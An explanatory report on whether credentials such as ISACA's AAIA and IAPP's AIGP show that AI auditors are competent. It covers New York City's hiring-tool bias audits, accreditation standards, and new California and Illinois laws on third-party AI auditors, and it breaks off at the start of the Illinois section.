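# Credentials for AI auditors and whether they show competence

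## What AI auditors do and what a credential can certify

An AI auditor examines an AI system, or its developer's controls, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditing is part of AI assurance, the wider work of measuring and reporting whether an AI system can be trusted. Assurance also includes impact assessments, which estimate how a system will affect people before it is used, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports at least 524 companies in the British assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees.

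Demand for audits is growing, partly because governments have begun to ask for them. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord that calls on large AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not say who qualifies to do the work. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the complaint is plausible because New York City left much the same gap in its law on hiring software.

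Several organisations now offer credentials to people who want to audit AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) names BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which offers a course and certificate in AI governance. Clients, regulators and the public want to know whether a credential holder can do the work. A credential might instead serve mainly to keep competitors out and advertise status.

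### An audit of a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen job applicants in the city unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), employers' core obligations under the law include engaging an independent auditor to do this audit every year.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains a worked example. An employer wants to use a tool that reads résumés and schedules interviews. The tool's vendor gives an auditor records of past applicants from several employers. For each group of applicants the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share whom the tool moved forward, and then an impact ratio:

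impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex. Black men have an impact ratio of 0.806 relative to white men, the combination with the highest selection rate.

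Anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate these ratios, but interpreting them is harder. The lowest ratio in the example, 0.789, is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 in the data, and if it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. An auditor has to decide whether the low ratio reflects bias or chance in a small group. The rule lets the auditor either include or leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the published summary must give a reason for leaving it out. The calculations also omit 250 people whose sex or race the vendor did not know, and a good auditor would want to find out who they were.

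Whoever wants to use or sell the tool chooses the auditor. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, the employer is responsible for ensuring that the tool is audited, though the vendor may arrange the audit. Most of the people who rely on the result did not choose the auditor. The employer must publish a summary, which applicants can read, but a bad result does not by itself require the employer to stop using the tool.

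Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need reliable checks on what the largest AI developers promise. Much of the evidence in these audits is confidential, so they cannot repeat the auditor's work. They have to judge the auditor instead, and a credential is one of the few things about an auditor that outsiders can see.

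A credential would make no legal difference in New York City, which keeps no list of approved auditors. The city's rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" and disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The definition does not require auditors to pass an examination or have any training or experience.

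### Auditing a company and testing a model

Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that does too well. Two auditors could audit this promise in different ways. One could examine management processes by reading the policy, inspecting the test records, interviewing staff and confirming that somebody with the power to stop a release saw the results. Groves and colleagues call this kind of work a "compliance audit". The other could carry out a technical evaluation by trying to get the model to break into a computer.

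An auditor who reviews records and an auditor who tests models can each miss problems the other would catch. Records may show that every test was run even though the tests were too weak to find anything. A model may pass a strong test while the company runs a more dangerous model internally. Because of this second problem, Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous tests of isolated models are not enough and that auditors should examine the whole organisation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also calls for assessments that cover both process and outcomes.

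Process audits have drawn sharper criticism than technical evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and several of the 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted its value as a measure. One auditor said that a company could satisfy some of its criteria with either a tiny or an enormous effort, and that both would count as compliance. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common that problem is. Technical evaluation is also uncertain, because it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

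The two jobs require different skills. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that governance audit roles rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical roles need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Desai, who works in the industry, makes the same division and adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of a system. Technical skill may also not carry over from one kind of system to another. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

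Practitioners work in teams to cover the skills an audit needs. Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted technical fluency, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of risk management, and they thought it unlikely that any one person would have all of these in depth. A personal credential can therefore certify at most one member's share of those skills.

### Kinds of credential

Four words recur in plans for the field, and people use them loosely.

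| Term | Meaning | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A voluntary mark for a person who meets a body's requirements; others may still do the work | Certified Medical Assistant in the United States |
| Registration | Entry on an official list, sometimes compulsory, usually without a test of skill | Construction contractors in many US states |
| Licensing | A legal rule that only people who meet set requirements may do the work | Physicians |
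| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify | Medical laboratories in the UK |

The name on a credential is a poor guide to its type. *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), the National Governors Association's guide for US states, gives the example of the "certified nurse aide". Only people with that certificate may provide certain services in a federally regulated nursing home, so in substance it is a licence. "Registration" can also mean different things in the US and the UK. In the American guide, a person registers by sending the state a name, an address and a description of services. In the UK government's roadmap, professional registration involves assessing a person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, which is much more demanding than many certificates.

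About 87% of American computer and mathematical workers have neither a licence nor a certification. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* shows that 6.4% of them had a licence and 6.9% had a certification alone, compared with 21.6% and 2.5% of all American workers. People who come to AI auditing from software or data science therefore come from fields where one can infer very little about a person from a missing credential.

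Credentials for people also differ from credentials for firms, and AI auditing has both for the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A developer can obtain a certificate that its management of AI meets the standard. The firm that issues the certificate can seek accreditation, which UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was piloting in 2025. An individual can become certified as a lead auditor for the standard, like one practitioner described in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales. A buyer who sees "ISO 42001" on a website could be looking at any of the three. The developer's certificate is not evidence of anyone's skill as an auditor. The firm's accreditation gives some confidence in its procedures, but the buyer still does not know which employees will do the audit. The individual's certificate covers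 one person, who may be the only qualified member of the team.

The UK government also considered a quality mark for audit methods, such as a procedure for bias testing. It judged the market too immature for that, partly because certifying a method may suggest a consensus that does not exist. The public is probably unaware of these distinctions. Groves and colleagues cite a UK poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

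### Competence and independence

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) says that licences and certifications show that a person has the specific knowledge or skill needed for a job. Whether they do so in a new occupation is in doubt, so it helps to be exact about what a credential would have to show.

A competent auditor can find the faults that matter, judge their importance and report them correctly. This requires at least knowledge, skill at finding faults, and judgement. In the hiring audit, the auditor needs to know what an impact ratio is, what the city's rule requires and why a ratio based on 17 people is unstable. An auditor skilled at finding faults might discover something nobody pointed out, for example that most of the 250 people missing from the calculations belonged to one group. Deciding whether that discovery should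 lead the report or go in a note at the end takes judgement.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to examine, because a written test is enough. To test fault-finding, candidates need a realistic system whose faults the examiner already knows. Judgement is harder still to examine, because experienced auditors may disagree about the right answer. A credential can therefore accurately record what its holder knows without showing a buyer whether the holder can find faults or exercise good judgement. SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, makes a related distinction between skills, which a person applies, and "literacy", the background a person must understand to apply them well. Under SFIA, auditors need a deeper ability to interrogate technical systems but are not responsible for running them.

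Nobody has yet settled the full list of competencies AI auditors need. The UK government wrote in September 2025 that it was unclear what combination of skills assurance professionals require. It also found the quality of existing certifications difficult to establish, and noted that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, had issued any of them. Buyers therefore had no check from UKAS on the bodies issuing the certificates, though lack of accreditation does not prove that a certificate is bad. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, a national consortium launched in June 2026 has the task of drawing up a skills and competencies framework in its first year.

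Independence, meaning freedom from pressure to please the client, is separate from competence. A reader may be unable to tell whether an auditor left out faults to please the client or lacked the skill to find them. If one auditor finds 80% of the serious faults in a system but reports only half of those to keep the client, and another finds 40% and reports them all, readers of either report learn of 40% of the faults. More training might help the second auditor a great deal, but it would do little to make the first report everything they find.

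An auditor described as "independent" in a report may also have been hired by the organisation under audit. In Groves and colleagues' glossary, an outside auditor hired by that organisation is a second party, and a third-party auditor has no contract with it. New York City's rule, by contrast, counts an auditor hired by the employer as independent. Brundage and colleagues would allow paid outside auditors, with safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also ask for deep expertise, which these safeguards would not provide.

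### The question in testable form

A credential shows competence if its holders find more of the real faults than similar people without it, and if buyers can tell this from the credential. An experiment could test both.

The word "similar" matters in the first question. If people with ten years' experience in machine learning tend to collect a one-week certificate, they will find more faults than novices who lack it, and a careless comparison would attribute the difference to the certificate instead of the experience. A fair study would match the two groups on experience and education, then give everyone the same systems, access and time. It would count false alarms as well as faults found, because an auditor could catch every fault by flagging everything.

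The two questions could have different answers. Holders might outperform their peers, but if buyers could already have predicted the difference from a CV, the credential gives them no new information. Or a course might teach nothing but attract mainly capable people, so a buyer who knows little else about the candidates would still benefit from preferring those who took it (economists study this as screening and signalling). A researcher could test whether credentials help buyers by asking clients to choose between auditors, with and without seeing their credentials, and checking whether they chose better auditors when they could see the credentials.

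No published study appears to have made either comparison for AI auditors. The audit methods themselves often lack this kind of support, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* lists empirical evidence of effectiveness among the requirements that a sound approach still has to meet. The available evidence is indirect. The rules of existing credentials show what holders had to do to get them, and economic theory describes when a credential that takes money or effort to earn can separate able people from the rest. Studies of licensed occupations, and of whether exam results predict later performance at work, measure real outcomes, but in other jobs. Cybersecurity resembles AI auditing in subject matter, and accounting resembles it commercially because the client usually pays the auditor in both. Surveys and case studies of early AI audits cover AI auditors themselves, but in most real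 audits nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Experiments with planted faults, which are known defects that a researcher deliberately puts into a system, avoid that problem and come closest to the missing comparison.

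## What existing AI audit certifications test

ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, launched a certification called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in May 2025. Applicants must already hold a recognised qualification in auditing or accounting. To earn the certification, they must pass a multiple-choice exam, but they do not have to audit an AI system.

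### ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit

At launch, ISACA accepted three credentials from applicants: its own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), the Certified Internal Auditor, and the American Certified Public Accountant (CPA). In July 2025 it added six accounting designations, including the Canadian, Australian and Japanese equivalents of the American CPA. By May 2026, ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* listed sixteen credentials, including accounting designations from England and Wales, Nigeria and Hong Kong. Applicants who qualify through a credential other than CISA must also work in IT audit or IT advisory.

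The longer list admits more people with much the same background, and none of the sixteen credentials is a qualification in AI. An accountant in Lagos who works in IT audit can now take the exam, but a machine-learning engineer who has spent ten years finding faults in models must first qualify as an auditor or accountant.

The AAIA has no substantial work experience requirement of its own, so it relies on these earlier credentials for evidence of it. CISA, for example, normally requires at least five years of audit, control or related work, according to Certification Cost Guide's *CISA*.

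Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 questions, or 100 seconds for each. Every question has four options and one best answer, and wrong answers carry no penalty. Candidates may not bring notes, paper or a calculator. ISACA converts the number of correct answers to a scale from 200 to 800, with 450 needed to pass. The candidate guide does not give the conversion, so the pass mark cannot be read as 56% of answers correct. Only the total score determines whether a candidate passes, so someone who knows a lot about governance can make up for a weak grasp of testing.

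The exam costs $459 for ISACA members and $599 for everyone else, plus $50 to apply for the certificate after passing. Candidates can take it up to four times in twelve months, paying the full fee each time. Suppose someone slightly below the standard has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Candidates must wait 30 days after the first attempt and 90 after each of the next two, and many will study, so some who pass later will have improved, but a buyer can't tell which ones from the certificate alone.

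ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the content into three domains:

- AI governance and risk (33%) includes policy, risk management, privacy, ethics and regulation.
- AI operations (46%) includes data management, development, supervision, testing techniques, security threats and incident response.
- AI auditing tools and techniques (21%) includes planning, sampling, collecting evidence and writing reports.

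If the questions follow these weights, about 19 of the 90 concern the third domain, auditing tools and techniques. Some of those may have little to do with auditing AI, because ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes this domain as a test of whether auditors can use AI to improve their own audits.

ISACA also publishes 23 tasks that the exam covers. Nine are about an organisation's management programmes, such as data governance, privacy or supplier programmes. One is to evaluate algorithms and models, and its stated purpose is to align them with "business objectives, policies, and procedures". The AAIA is therefore more about auditing a company's processes than testing its models. A client would learn little from the credential about whether its holder can check if an AI system could help with a cyberattack.

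To keep the certificate, a holder needs ten hours of education in AI each year, an active qualifying credential, and an annual payment of $20 or $35. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* explains that ISACA checks the records of randomly selected holders. An attendance roster counts as evidence, so an auditor can renew without showing that they learned anything. Holders renew every three years through continuing education and don't retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, a listing in an occupational database sponsored by the US government. This is a weakness in a field that changes so quickly, because an auditor who passed in 2025 could still hold the certificate in 2029 without ever having shown that they can audit AI agents.

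### IAPP's AI Governance Professional

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has a similar exam for a broader group that includes auditors. When it launched its AI Governance Professional certification (AIGP) in March 2024, IAPP (2024) cited a need for "professionals in all industries" who could carry out responsible AI governance. The exam has no prerequisites, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, so the machine-learning engineer whom ISACA would turn away can take it, as can someone who has never worked with AI or audited anything.

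The AIGP exam has 100 questions, 85 of which are scored. Some questions are based on a scenario, and some have several correct answers, all of which the candidate must select to earn the mark. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* recommends at least 30 hours of study. A board of experts sets the pass mark after trial exams and statistical analysis. The fee is $649 for members and $799 for non-members, according to *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*, a guide from the exam-preparation company Open Exam Prep.

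| | ISACA's AAIA | IAPP's AIGP |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take it | Holders of 16 audit and accounting credentials | Anyone |
| Exam | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2.5 hours | 100 multiple-choice questions, 2.75 hours |
| Pass mark | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 |
| Must the candidate audit a real system? | No | No |
| Marking | Computer, against fixed answers | Computer, against fixed answers |
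| Exam fee (member / non-member) | $459 / $599 | $649 / $799 |
| Wait before first retake | 30 days | 7 days |
| Renewal | 30 hours of AI education over three years | 20 education credits over two years |
| Pass rate or validity study in the candidate guide | None | None |
| Number of holders | No figure in the candidate guide | No separate figure; over 41,000 people hold some IAPP certification |

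IAPP (2025) says in its handbook that the AIGP demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in developing and deploying AI. The AIGP is a multiple-choice exam, which cannot support a claim that strong. It can show that someone knows what an impact assessment is for, but not that they can do one well.

Without published pass rates, outsiders have little idea how selective either exam is. AIGP Test's *AIGP Pass Rate*, from another exam-preparation site, estimates that 45–55% of candidates pass the AIGP on their first attempt. The estimate relies on "community data", and people who discuss their results online may not be typical. Even an official pass rate would be hard to interpret, because it depends on both who takes the exam and how hard it is. A study of how certificate holders perform at work would be much more useful.

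Gallaher, an experienced candidate with two other IAPP certifications, failed the AIGP exam twice. *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam* attributes this to the exam rewarding "utopian" answers over what businesses can do in practice. This is a single case, and people who fail exams often blame the exam. If Gallaher is right, experienced practitioners should do worse than newcomers who studied the same amount. IAPP could test this by asking candidates about their experience and comparing their scores.

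### Lead auditors and smaller schemes

A third kind of personal certificate is for lead auditors, who run the teams that check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Training companies around the world teach courses for the role, usually lasting about a week and ending in an exam. Some issuers also require a record of past audits before they grant the full title, so lead auditors can have quite different amounts of practice. A buyer should ask which issuer awarded the certificate and how many audits the holder has led.

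The qualification is relevant to its holders' work, since they check whether a company has the policies, risk assessments and records that the standard requires. They can do this without testing a model. Even an excellent lead auditor cannot make up for a weak standard, if it is as weak a measure as some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought.

Three smaller schemes come from organisations with closer ties to AI auditing. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes its own sets of audit criteria and certifies people to audit against particular sets. Its certification should suit audits with fixed criteria, such as New York City's bias audits, better than open-ended searches for faults. BABL AI carries out audits itself, so its teachers can draw on real cases. CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineering association IEEE, has criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and it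 certifies AI products as well as people.

In each of these three schemes, one organisation sets the criteria or teaches the course and also issues the credential. This helps in a young field because the people who know most about the work design the training, but it also gives the issuer a stake in its students' success. A buyer would learn most by asking whether the candidate had to audit a real system and whether anyone outside the organisation marked the result.

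### Who checks the issuers and the audit firms

A certification issuer can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. An accreditation body checks whether the issuer bases its exam on an analysis of the job, treats candidates consistently and collects statistics on how the exam performs. The issuer must also keep training separate from certification. IAPP's instructors, for instance, know which topics the exam covers but cannot see the questions.

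IAPP has this accreditation for four of its privacy credentials. It did not have it for the AIGP in 2025, though it says the AIGP follows the same policies. The lack of accreditation is not strong evidence against the exam, because any new exam takes time to accumulate the test data needed to apply. IAPP has said that two of its smallest credentials lacked that data.

It is unclear whether the AAIA is accredited. O*NET OnLine describes it as accredited by the American National Standards Institute, but in its 2025 candidate guide, ISACA claims accreditation for four of its other certifications, including CISA, and does not mention the AAIA. The AAIA may have gained accreditation later, or the listing may be wrong. TRECCERT, a certification company, says its lead auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 was the first such certificate in the world to receive ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation from a national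 body.

Accreditation of this kind gives a buyer some assurance that the exam is fair and that the issuer did not simply sell the certificate. It does not show that holders find more faults than other auditors. An issuer can defend an exam as valid by showing that its questions match the job as practitioners describe it, and IAPP bases its exam topics partly on large surveys of professionals. That makes sense in a settled occupation, but AI auditors are still working out what their job involves. If most respondents review documents for a living, the exam will mostly test document review.

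A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify other companies' AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems of any kind, and adds requirements on what the firm's auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The firm judges whether its auditors meet the knowledge requirements, and an accreditation body checks how it does so. Neither standard requires auditors to pass a common exam or anyone to test the client's AI for dangerous behaviour.

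Accrediting a firm, unlike awarding the AAIA or AIGP, involves observing auditors during an audit. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls this a "witnessed assessment", and in September 2025 it was carrying them out in the UK, the US, China and India as part of its project on ISO/IEC 42001. Seven firms were close to finishing the process, including Schellman, which Desai runs, and twelve more had begun. UKAS had also formed a committee to define "what good looks like" in this kind of certification.

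An observer can notice when an auditor skips a step or accepts a vague answer, but will find it much harder to notice faults that the auditor misses, because the observer does not know what they are either. The observer also sees only some of the firm's auditors, and a client may get a team the observer has not seen. Accreditation bodies also look at paperwork. Sensiba, an American firm, says its accreditor examined its certification policies, procedures and performance, and reviewed its audit process and documents.

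### What issuers earn

ISACA and IAPP are non-profits, but certification is a substantial business for both. ISACA had revenue of $117 million and expenses of $106 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Information Systems Audit And Control Association Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. IAPP had revenue of $71.3 million that year, 89% of it from "program services", the activities the organisation exists to carry out, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. IAPP's 2023 filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *International Association of Privacy Professionals*, lists training and certification first among those activities. The revenue totals also include income from memberships and events, and do not show how much either organisation earns from AI credentials.

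Candidates can spend well over the price of the exam. For the AAIA, ISACA sells a review manual, a database of more than 200 practice questions, a workshop and an 11-hour online course. IAPP's online training for the AIGP costs $995 for members and $1,195 for others, according to *AIGP Certification* by Training Camp, which also sells training. A non-member who buys the IAPP course, passes the exam the first time and pays the compulsory $250 maintenance fee spends $2,244, including the exam fee.

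This income probably discourages practical exams. Once an issuer has written a multiple-choice exam, testing another thousand people costs it little. To test them on a real audit, it would have to build systems with faults in them, replace those systems when the answers leaked, and pay experts to mark the reports. The income does not prove that the exams are too easy, since an issuer can collect another fee when someone fails, and passing everyone will eventually damage its reputation.

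IAPP also makes it harder for its own candidates to build a better alternative. Before the exam, candidates must agree that for three years they will not create or contribute to certifications that compete with IAPP's. The clause may be meant to stop people from copying questions, but as worded it would also bar an experienced auditor who took the AIGP and found it inadequate from helping a rival develop a practical exam the following year.

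### The case for building on audit credentials

ISACA's argument for the AAIA is that experienced auditors already know how to audit and mainly need to learn about AI. They have planned audits, collected evidence, dealt with uncooperative clients and written reports that others rely on, so it would be wasteful to examine them on all of this again. They also belong to professional bodies that can discipline members for breaking their codes of ethics, which is more than a client can usually expect from a freelance model tester. More than 200,000 people have obtained CISA since 1978, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the CISA exam?*. If even a small share of them learned enough about AI, the supply of AI auditors would grow quickly.

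This is a good argument for process audits. An auditor who has spent years checking whether banks follow their own rules on access to computer systems can probably learn to check whether an AI developer follows its rules on releasing models. The argument is weaker for technical evaluation. ISACA says that AI auditors need to know about the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics, and that deep learning lacks the transparent logic of traditional IT systems. Yet none of the exam's 17 subtopics is devoted to statistics or mathematics, though those on sampling and data analytics come close. An accountant who samples invoices usually knows what a false one looks like, but that experience is of little help in finding a model fault that may appear only when a user words a request in an unusual way.

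The prerequisites also make it hard to tell what the AAIA adds. If holders are good auditors, that might be due to the five years of work behind their CISA, so a fair comparison is with CISA holders of similar experience who lack the AAIA.

The main objection to both exams is that multiple-choice questions test knowledge and not the ability to find faults. For example, an examiner could use New York City's worked example, in which a group of 17 applicants has an impact ratio of 0.789, and ask what the auditor should do first. The best answer might be to check whether chance could explain the result. A candidate could easily answer correctly and still miss the problem in a real audit, where the figure would be one of dozens in a spreadsheet and nobody would point it out.

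Multiple-choice exams have advantages, however. Ninety questions can cover far more topics than one practical exercise, and all candidates face the same marking standard, whereas two experts grading the same audit report might disagree about whether it should pass. Well-written scenarios can also test some judgement, because the candidate has to decide which of several reasonable actions matters most. Auditors also need the knowledge these exams test, since someone who has never heard of an impact ratio is unlikely to notice that one is wrong.

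A failing score on the AAIA may be more informative to a buyer than a passing one, but buyers see only the passes. Someone who repeatedly fails probably lacks knowledge that an auditor needs, while someone who passes has that knowledge but may not be able to use it. Researchers have studied the link between written exam scores and job performance in many other occupations. Some cybersecurity certifications already require candidates to break into working computer systems, so a practical exam for AI auditors would be feasible, though expensive.

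## Laws and government plans that decide who may audit AI

Auditors can work without a certification from ISACA, IAPP or others, but California will restrict who may do some AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under one of them, AB 1405, auditors must join a state register before they can legally offer, sell or conduct certain AI audits from January 1, 2029. They can join without passing an exam or showing any experience.

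Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire a competent auditor every year and let them choose the auditor. A bill in Congress would license the organisations that assess those developers. The British government wants to develop an AI auditing profession before regulating it.

### California's register

AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits. The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish would probably count. A private test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks might not, unless the client needs that test to comply with a California law.

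The register may apply to few audits of the largest developers at first, because California does not require them to hire an auditor. Its law on frontier models, the most capable AI models, only requires these developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and says New York's law takes the same approach.

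To register, an auditor gives California's Government Operations Agency its business name, contact details, a list of the state laws it audits under, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also pays an annual fee. An auditor with no certifications can still register, and the law gives all certifications and accreditations the same weight, regardless of how long they took to earn.

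The auditor must also submit its standard operating procedure, and a buyer could learn more from this than from the certifications. If the auditor claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, the procedure must describe the basis for the claim. A firm that had tried its methods on systems with known faults could publish its success rate on the register. But an auditor that makes no such claim doesn't have to describe this basis, and any auditor may black out trade secrets.

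A registered auditor must make sure that the people on each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise. The rule is sensible for work that needs several kinds of expert, but nobody checks the team before the audit begins. The agency may investigate if someone reports a violation, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation.

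Complaints catch conflicts of interest better than they catch incompetence. An auditor's employee can see that a colleague is negotiating for a job with the client, which the law forbids during the audit. But employees can't report a fault that the whole team missed, and a client who receives a clean report has little reason to complain. The law does protect employees who report violations, and they are the people most likely to know that nobody on a team understood the model.

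Auditors must also report anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence. An auditor who did not know the sex or race of 250 job applicants, as in New York City's worked example, would have to report that gap. This helps a reader judge the work without relying on a credential. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the organisation under audit, so the public may never see it.

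### What the register restricts and what it screens

The fee may keep out more auditors than the disclosures do. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law as signed caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered that whole estimate, each auditor would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year if 500 registered, or $50,000 to $100,000 if 100 did. The actual fee could be much lower, since the estimate is for a different version and the legislature could pay part of the cost from general taxes.

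A flat fee puts small specialist firms at a disadvantage, regardless of how well they find faults. A fee of $15,000 would be trivial for a large accounting firm, but two machine-learning engineers who do three audits a year would have to add $5,000 to the price of each audit to cover it. The agency could reduce this problem by basing the fee on revenue, if its fee-setting powers allow it.

The register probably screens out some dishonest auditors, because anyone who registers must put their claims in writing on a public website, keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, and accept that the state may investigate them. It does much less to separate skilled auditors from honest but unskilled ones, who can fill in the form just as easily.

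Buyers may nevertheless read registration as approval. Auditors must display their registration number "clearly and conspicuously" in every advertisement for covered audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but the advertisements don't have to include that statement. Someone who sees only the advertisement could easily assume that California has tested the auditor.

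AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, that registered auditors must follow. If the agency used this power to require an exam or a practical test, registration would test skill and in effect become a licence. The law does not require the agency to adopt any further standards.

### The provision for accountants

Licensed accountants have an easier path. They must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, objectivity and integrity if they follow their own profession's standards. Their audit reports also count as compliant if they follow those standards and cover the required subjects. The provision extends to accounting firms and their employees, including those who are not accountants.

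The competence rules are on the same list as the independence rules, so the provision also covers the requirement that a team collectively have the necessary skills, and any further standards the agency adopts. Suppose the agency requires every registered auditor in 2031 to pass a practical test in finding faults. A firm of machine-learning engineers would have to pass it. Read literally, the law would treat an accounting firm that followed accounting standards as having already met the requirement. The agency or a court might read the provision more narrowly.

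Accountants still have a duty to be competent. The law names their professional code, which requires competence and due care, so an accountant who audited an AI developer without anyone who understood AI would be breaking that code. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates and reports back. The board has long experience of judging whether an accountant was careless with a company's books, but judging whether a team should have noticed a hidden behaviour in a model would be new to it.

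The provision has practical advantages. Accountants already have detailed rules on independence, and making them prove compliance with two overlapping sets would be wasteful. They can also lose the licence their whole business depends on, which is a heavier penalty than removal from a new register. These are good reasons to accept accounting rules on independence, but weaker reasons to accept them on technical competence, where accountants are least likely to have an advantage.

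Only accountants get this treatment. An accredited testing laboratory or a holder of an AI audit certification must satisfy the agency's rules directly. Legislators added the provision for accountants late, and an earlier version of the law, which would have started enrolment in 2027, did not contain it. That version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars individuals from taking such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

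### A voluntary designation for expert organisations

California's other new law, SB 813, creates a credential meant to show expertise. The Government Operations Agency will give the designation "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to some auditors that it considers to have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

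According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and enough documents for the agency to check their claims. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for choosing among them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its measures, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

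How well designation separates good auditors from bad ones depends on criteria that do not exist yet. The law allows the agency to define sufficient expertise as two employees with computer science degrees, or to give applicants a model with hidden faults and count how many they find. It also requires the agency to form working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would know what a useful test looks like, but their employers, as the auditors' likely clients, might prefer an easy one.

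The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and any changes in its funding or governance. The report does not have to include how many faults the IVO found or was later shown to have missed, so the agency could go on trusting an IVO for years without learning whether its audits work.

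CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under an earlier version of the bill, if a certified model harmed someone and that person sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, and a reason to choose whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy. Under the signed law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

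Under the two Californian laws, buyers will see similar-looking credentials from the same agency. A registered auditor has filled in a form, while a designated IVO has persuaded the agency that it has expertise. The agency will need to make that difference obvious.

### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

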